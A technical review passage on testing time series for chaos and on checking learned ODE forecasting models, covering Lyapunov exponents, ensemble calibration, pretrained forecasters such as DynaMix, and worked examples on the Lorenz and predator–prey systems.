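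Mohan, Ambika and Meena (2025), in *Deep learning for classifying dynamical states from time series via recurrence plots*, also tested their network on new systems. The network uses recurrence plots to sort recordings into seven classes, including chaos, hyperchaos (chaos with more than one positive Lyapunov exponent) and three kinds of noise. It was 96.9% accurate on systems from the training set at new parameter values. Most of its mistakes confused chaos with hyperchaos, which hardly matters for screening. If both count as chaos, the network detected all 200 chaotic series and gave six false positives among the other 500.

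The network also correctly classified 30 simulated recordings from three systems it had never seen. But all three were chaotic or hyperchaotic, so this test couldn't reveal false positives, the main weakness of the older networks. The real recordings included only one periodic example, a variable star, which the network classified correctly. Mohan and colleagues also report that accuracy on periodic and chaotic signals gradually falls as a signal's average or the size of its swings drifts over time.

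Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, avoid the problem of unfamiliar systems by training a new network, a reservoir computer, on each recording. The network uses the values up to x(t) to predict the change x(t+2) − x(t+1). They classify the recording as chaotic if the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes is above 0.5 on parts of the recording held back from training, and as noise otherwise.

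Leaving out x(t+1) prevents noise from appearing predictable. In white noise, the changes x(t+1) − x(t) and x(t+2) − x(t+1) both contain x(t+1), with opposite signs, so one predicts the other with a squared correlation of 0.25 even though the values themselves are unpredictable. With x(t+1) left out, the score was close to 1 for seven chaotic systems and below about 0.1 for six kinds of noise.

But a repeating cycle is also easy to predict and should get a high score, so the method could replace the first step of the Chaos Decision Tree but not the last. Choi and colleagues also found that much of a recording of Parkinson's tremor was predictable, and they suspect the tremor mixes deterministic and random motion. Toker and colleagues had counted this kind of tremor as random, so the correct answer is sometimes uncertain even for the real recordings researchers use to check their tests.

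### The chance that a result is wrong

The chance that a particular result is wrong also depends on how common chaos is among similar systems. Suppose a test detects 90% of chaotic systems and gives false positives for 10% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 systems are chaotic, the test misses 10 of them and correctly gives negative results for 810 others, so 10 of its 820 negative results are wrong, or about 1%. If 500 of the 1,000 are chaotic, 50 of its 500 negative results are wrong, or 10%.

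The table repeats this calculation with the error rates that Rogers and colleagues measured on short simulated series.

| Test | Negative result hides chaos, if 10% of systems are chaotic | Same, if 50% are | Positive result is right, if 10% are | Same, if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Jacobian-based exponent | 3% | 23% | 66% | 95% |
| Permutation entropy | 3% | 24% | 31% | 80% |
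| Rosenstein's direct exponent | 3% | 19% | 13% | 58% |
| Chaos Decision Tree | 8% | 43% | 60% | 93% |

If half the systems are chaotic, a negative result from the Chaos Decision Tree on a short series lowers the chance of chaos only from 50% to 43%, while a positive result raises it to 93%. Rosenstein's method is of little use as an alarm when chaos is rare, because only 13% of its positive results are right.

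A forecaster rarely knows how common chaos is, but similar systems can give some idea. In Rogers and colleagues' survey, the Jacobian-based test found chaos in 16% of mammal populations and about 80% of plankton populations. If those were the true shares, about 5% of the test's negative results would be wrong for mammals and about 55% for plankton.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. With two such tests, each as accurate as the one in the example, and chaos in half of all systems, only about 1% of systems that test negative twice would be chaotic. But a short or noisy recording can cause errors in both tests, so a second negative result usually lowers the chance of chaos by less than this.

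## Checking the trained model and choosing what to forecast

A test on the data can suggest that a system is chaotic, but the forecaster has to examine the trained ODE model to find out whether it is chaotic too. Examining the model catches many bad models, but it can't replace the test on the data, because a model that is regular when the system is chaotic can look very reliable.

### Checks on a fitted model

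The simplest check is to vary the starting state slightly and measure how far the forecasts spread apart. With a latent ODE model, a forecaster can add random errors the size of the measurement noise to the observations, encode each altered copy, and run perhaps 50 forecasts from the resulting hidden states. The logarithm of the spread between the decoded forecasts should eventually rise roughly linearly with time, with a slope near the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The spread should level off when two forecasts typically differ by about √2 times the variable's standard deviation, as two unrelated states would. If it levels off much lower, the forecasts are losing amplitude, are still correlated, or come from an attractor that is too small.

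The model's own Lyapunov exponents can be computed from the variational equations, using the Jacobian of the learned f in place of the true one. Ko and colleagues averaged the results from 50 starting states for each model. The finite-time exponents for individual starting states are also worth checking, over windows as long as the intended forecast. If they range from 0 to 2 over 2 time units, a small error stays the same size from some starts and grows 55-fold from others. Forecasts of held-out data should have larger errors from the sensitive starts. If they don't, the model is probably unstable in the wrong parts of the state space.

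A latent ODE model needs both checks, because its decoder can make the forecasts move apart for a while even if the hidden motion isn't chaotic. The forecaster should first switch off any random noise in the model, since the noise can mask a loss of chaos.

Long-run statistics reveal other errors. Hemmer and Durstewitz run each model for 10,000 steps and compare the states it visits, and its power spectrum, with those of the real system. A power spectrum shows how strong each frequency is. A repeating cycle has a few narrow peaks, while chaotic motion usually has a broad spectrum. They measure the difference with the Hellinger distance. If p and q are the two spectra, each scaled to add up to 1, it is

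D = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ))

The distance D is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra with no frequencies in common. If the real system's power is spread evenly over ten frequencies and the model's power is all at one of them, D is √(1 − √0.1), or about 0.83.

Even a perfect model would not score exactly 0, because both runs are finite. To get a baseline, Ko and colleagues, who use a different distance, also measured it between two independent samples of 5,000 points from the true system. Someone who has only a recording can get a similar baseline by comparing its two halves.

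### Why a calm model proves nothing

If training has removed the chaos from a model, its largest Lyapunov exponent is zero or negative, and its forecasts from slightly different starting points stay close together. A forecaster who takes these results as evidence about the real system will conclude that it is predictable. This reasoning is circular because the model's wrong Jacobian produces both the forecasts and the results that seem to confirm they are reliable.

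The way out is to compare the model's exponent with one estimated independently, from the true equations or directly from the recording.

| Independent evidence | Model's largest exponent | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | Positive and similar | The model may be usable up to the horizon |
| Chaotic | Zero, negative or much too low | The model has lost some or all of the chaos |
| Regular | Zero or negative | The two agree, and longer forecasts may be possible |
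| Regular | Clearly positive | The model has added chaos, or the test missed it |
| Undecided | Zero or negative | The question is still open |

The size of the exponent matters as well as its sign. If the tolerance is 100 times the starting error, a model whose exponent is 0.3 when it should be 0.9 gives an estimated horizon of 15.4 time units instead of 5.1.

Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, show how easily the chaos can disappear. Their forecaster, DynaBase, finds the recorded state c that is nearest to the current state z and looks up the state c′ that followed it. In its simplest form, it predicts

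z(next) = c′ + α · (z − c)

Suppose the current value is 2.3, the nearest recorded value is 2.0, and the recording went from 2.0 to 2.6. With α = 0, the forecast is 2.6, a copy of the recording. With α = 1, it is 2.9, which keeps the gap of 0.3, and with α = 1.01, the gap grows by 1%. Values of α above 1 therefore make nearby forecasts move apart.

The team fitted DynaBase to 54 chaotic systems in two ways. Minimising the squared error one step ahead mostly gave values of α below 1, and the fitted models' largest exponents correlated at only 0.18 with the true ones. Matching the long-run distribution of states gave a typical α of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.90. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their errors over ten steps, so a short forecasting test would not have shown which one had preserved the chaos. DynaBase is far simpler than a learned ODE model, so these figures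 don't indicate how often learned ODE models fail.

The models' exponents in this comparison came from Rosenstein's method, which treats a model's output like any other recording. A forecaster can also check the test itself by generating model output with the same length, sampling and noise as the data and applying the same test to both. If a model known to be regular also tests as chaotic once the noise is added, the test can't distinguish chaos from noise in that recording.

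The independent estimate should not come from another network trained in the same way. Ko and colleagues point out that fitting a learned ODE model and differentiating it is one way to estimate the system's Jacobian, so an estimate made this way can contain the same error as the model being tested.

### When separately trained models agree

Researchers often train several copies of a model from different random weights and measure uncertainty by how much the copies disagree. *Frequency-Domain Neural ODEs for Modeling Non-Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for example, trains five learned ODE models and interprets close agreement among them as high confidence in the learned physics.

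*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a study of river-flow forecasts, explains what can go wrong. It splits each model's error into two parts:

error of model m = b + δₘ

All the models share the error b because they have the same data, design and loss. The error δₘ differs between models because it depends on the random weights and the order of the training data. The ensemble's spread measures only δₘ. If b is 3 and δₘ has a standard deviation of 0.5, five models have a spread of about 0.5, but their average is typically wrong by about 3. Training 100 models would not reduce b. If short training windows or a squared-error loss have removed the chaos from every model, the resulting error is part of b and does not affect the spread.

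Latent models, which evolve hidden variables, may be especially prone to overconfidence. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) compared ensembles of fast substitutes for chemical simulations. The latent models agreed more closely with one another than fully connected networks did, but their spread was much smaller relative to their true error and was a poorer guide to which predictions were wrong.

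An ensemble's spread is still a better guide to its error when its models are trained independently. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* tested ensembles that predict a robot's motion. In an ensemble released by other researchers, the squared error after one step was 174 times what the spread implied. With five independently trained models, the ratio was 2.6, though on different test data.

Varying the training data as well can expose more of the uncertainty. In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 networks that map one function to another, such as a material's properties to its temperature. Random initial weights often caused most of the variation in overall error, but ensembles that varied only those weights could understate the uncertainty, especially for individual predictions. Varying the window length and the loss would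 also make sense for a chaotic system, because these can determine whether the trained model stays chaotic.

A Bayesian model can have the same problem. It gives more probability to weights that fit the data better under its assumptions, so if those assumptions favour regular motion, it may give nearly all the probability to regular models. Sale and colleagues argue that whether a model has the right form "cannot be answered from inside any single model".

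There seems to be little direct evidence on how well Bayesian learned ODE models are calibrated for chaotic systems, and the published results for other Bayesian models are mixed. *Predictions with limited data* (2025) found that a Bayesian network constrained by a known, non-chaotic differential equation was overconfident. By contrast, *Active Learning with Bayesian Multi-Fidelity Laplace Neural Operators for Oscillatory Parametric PDEs* (2025) reports well-calibrated uncertainty on a Lorenz test, using only nine detailed trajectories. It describes the motion as oscillatory, so the result may be weak evidence about forecasts near the chaotic horizon.

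Disagreement among the models is more informative than agreement, because it means at least some of them are wrong, while models that agree may all be wrong in the same way.

Error bars can also come from the errors of past forecasts. *HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) trains a second network to find earlier forecasts with a similar starting state, current state and elapsed time, then uses their errors to set the error bars for the new forecast. This avoids the circular reasoning because the errors come from comparison with real data. But it works only if the system still behaves as it did when those forecasts were made.

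### Avoiding chaos or forecasting it

Sampson and Melchior advise users to avoid systems in chaotic states. Researchers who reconstruct chaotic systems from data instead change the training, use point forecasts only up to the horizon, and judge the model beyond it by its long-run statistics.

Whether to forecast a chaotic system depends largely on what the forecast is for. If someone needs the exact state 20 Lyapunov times ahead from ordinary measurements, no training method will help, and avoiding the forecast is right. But someone who needs the next two Lyapunov times, or the share of time the system spends above a danger level, can still get a useful forecast.

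Li and colleagues fitted learned ODE models to 10,000 noisy points from the Lorenz system at ρ = 28. As an example of what training can achieve, the table shows how long their forecasts stayed within 0.3 standard deviations of the truth, averaged over 30 starting points.

| Noise in the training data | Standard training (Lyapunov times) | With the weak form (Lyapunov times) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.55 | 2.70 |
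| 1% | 1.88 | 2.77 |
| 5% | 1.39 | 2.90 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 |

At 5% noise, the weak form, a loss that filters noise, doubled the average length of a useful forecast to 2.9 Lyapunov times. Individual forecasts lasted from 0.63 to 5.77 Lyapunov times, so a forecaster who promised 2.9 every time would often be wrong.

Without noise, training on the weak form alone gave longer forecasts than standard training (3.19 Lyapunov times) but matched the long-run distribution less well.

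Hemmer and Durstewitz train with sparse teacher forcing, which replaces the model's state at chosen intervals with one inferred from the data. The intervals are short enough to keep the gradients from exploding but long enough for the model to learn from its own forecasts. In their tests, a well-chosen interval was essential.

A forecast near or beyond the horizon should describe many possible futures. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) makes this point for noisy Lorenz data and recommends networks that predict a mixture of several outcomes. An ensemble from a good chaotic model also describes many possible futures. *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations* (2026) found that perturbing an ensemble changed how fast its members became unrelated, but did not increase the system's long-run variance. A late forecast from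 such an ensemble therefore describes the system's usual behaviour and contains almost no information about its present state.

The advice to avoid chaos seems too strong for learned ODE models in general. It is more reasonable for Sampson and Melchior's own model, because nobody appears to have tested whether its path-length penalty preserves chaos.

### Pretrained forecasters

A pretrained model forecasts a new system by continuing a stretch of the system's data, called the context, without further training. DynaMix is one such model, with only about 10,000 parameters. Hemmer and Durstewitz trained it on roughly 600,000 simulated trajectories from 34 systems and tested it on 54 others, giving it 2,000 points of context for each.

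DynaMix reproduced the long-run behaviour of these systems much better than the general forecasting models Chronos and TimesFM, and better than Panda, which was trained on chaotic systems. Over ten steps it was about as accurate as the best of them. It also did about as well as models trained separately on each system, including learned ODE models. For the Lorenz system, about 500 points of context were often enough. DynaMix's forecasts followed a repeating cycle when the real system did.

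In February 2026, Durstewitz and colleagues called DynaMix the only pretrained model they knew of that could reconstruct new systems in this way. By July, Hemmer and colleagues had matched or beaten it on most measures with DynaBase, a simple method. Even with α fixed at 1.006 for every system, DynaBase did about as well as models trained on each system separately. Much of the success therefore seems to come from having a good recording of the attractor. Any larger model should have to beat DynaBase.

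But DynaBase with α fixed above 1 can't be used to test for chaos. It makes nearby forecasts diverge whether or not the real system is chaotic, so treating a positive exponent from it as evidence of chaos would be circular too.

Pretrained models still have a limited forecast horizon. Zhai and colleagues tried Panda and Chronos-2 on their simulated food chain. Panda was accurate for several cycles, but neither model gave good long-term forecasts. Changing regimes also remain a problem, and Hemmer and Durstewitz report severe difficulties when a system's statistics change or it reaches a tipping point.

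### An order of work

The following procedure puts the cheapest and most certain checks first.

1. **Count the variables.** If the real system is a smooth ODE with fewer than three variables and no dependence on time, it can't be chaotic. Skip to step 5 and validate the model in the usual way.
2. **Use the equations if they are known.** Calculate the largest exponent at the forecast's parameter values, and at other values that the data allow. If these include both regular and chaotic regimes, treat the system as undecided.
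3. **Otherwise, test the recording.** Check its length, noise and sampling, then run at least two tests that tend to fail for different reasons. If they disagree, or their error rates are too high to settle the matter, the result is undecided.
4. **Set the horizon before training.** For a chaotic system, use the independent exponent, the starting error and the tolerance. If the required lead time is longer than the horizon, stop work on a point forecast and consider whether long-run statistics would be useful.
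5. **Train the model and check it.** Compare its spread, exponents and long-run statistics with the independent evidence. If the model fails, change the training method. If it keeps failing, don't use it for anything that held-out data haven't confirmed.
6. **Issue only what the checks support.** This may be an ensemble up to the horizon, long-run statistics beyond it, both or neither.
7. **Keep testing new data.** If the regime seems to have changed, withdraw the forecast and return to step 2 or 3.

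Repeated testing produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false positive rate, run every week on fresh data from a regular system, would give an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If the forecaster acts only after two positive results in a row, the rate falls to about one every eight years, provided the tests' errors are independent. But the second result takes another week, and the errors aren't independent if the test windows share data.

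A sudden rise in one-step forecast errors can give an earlier warning than the exponent of a model with a fixed f, which stays the same until someone retrains the model.

### A two-variable predator–prey model

The classic predator–prey equations, for prey x and predators y, are

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

With only two variables, the search for chaos ends at step 1. The equations also provide an unusually strict check on the trained model. Along any true trajectory, the quantity

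V = cx − d ln x + by − a ln y

never changes. A forecaster who knows the equations can calculate V along the learned forecast, and any drift shows that the model is leaving the correct cycle.

The model still needs checking because its hidden state can have more variables than the real system. Sampson and Melchior used eight hidden variables for this problem, so their model could in principle be chaotic even though the populations are not. The model's largest Lyapunov exponent should be close to zero.

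If these checks succeed, a forecast over many cycles is reasonable, although a 1% error in the period puts the forecast off by a fifth of a cycle after 20 cycles. This applies to the equations but not to every real pair of species, because seasons or a third species would add a variable. The forecaster would then have to continue to step 2 or 3.

### The Lorenz system at ρ = 28

The known equations give a largest Lyapunov exponent of 0.906, so the system is chaotic. If the starting error is 0.05 and the user can tolerate an error of 2.5, the forecast horizon is ln(2.5/0.05)/0.906, or 4.3 time units, which is about six circuits of a lobe.

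A learned model adds its own errors, so the usable lead time will be shorter. At 5% noise, Li and colleagues' forecasts lasted 2.90 Lyapunov times on average, or about 3.2 time units, but the worst lasted only 0.7 time units. A cautious forecaster would test many held-out starting points and choose the lead time at which, say, nine in ten forecasts are still acceptable.

The model's Lyapunov exponents should be close to 0.906, 0 and −14.57, and a long trajectory should spend about half its time on each lobe. If the largest exponent is −0.1, the forecaster should reject the model, even if the forecasts in its ensemble agree closely.

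If the model passes, the forecaster can issue an ensemble forecast for the first few time units. For time 50, they can use the long-run distribution to give the probability that x will be above 10, but they can't justify predicting which lobe the system will be on.

### A noisy record of 100 points

Suppose we have 100 yearly counts of an animal population and no known equations. The Jacobian-based test finds no chaos, but permutation entropy does. Together, the two results raise the chance of chaos only from 50% to 55%, assuming independent errors and the error rates that Rogers and colleagues measured on short ecological series. If just 10% of similar populations are chaotic, the chance rises only to 12%, so the data are inconclusive in both cases.

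A trained model can't show whether the system is chaotic either. If five learned ODE models agree on a smooth cycle, the cycle may be real, or all five may have averaged over noisy data. The long-run statistics are also hard to check. With 50 points in each half of the record, the share of years above the median has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even if the years are independent. DynaMix, a pretrained model, often needed about 500 points for the noise-free Lorenz system, so pretraining is unlikely to make up for such a short record.

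Short forecasts may still be possible. The forecaster can train the model on the first 60 years, then forecast up to five years ahead from various points in the remaining 40. The model's errors can be compared with those from predicting the long-run average and from repeating the last count. The model is worth using only at lead times where it clearly beats both. Its errors at each lead time can serve as rough error bars, though 40 years contain only eight non-overlapping five-year forecasts.

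If the model beats the simple rules up to two years ahead, the forecaster can publish a two-year forecast with those error bars and state that the tests for chaos were inconclusive. Any decision that depends on the population ten years ahead should allow for at least the full range of past counts.
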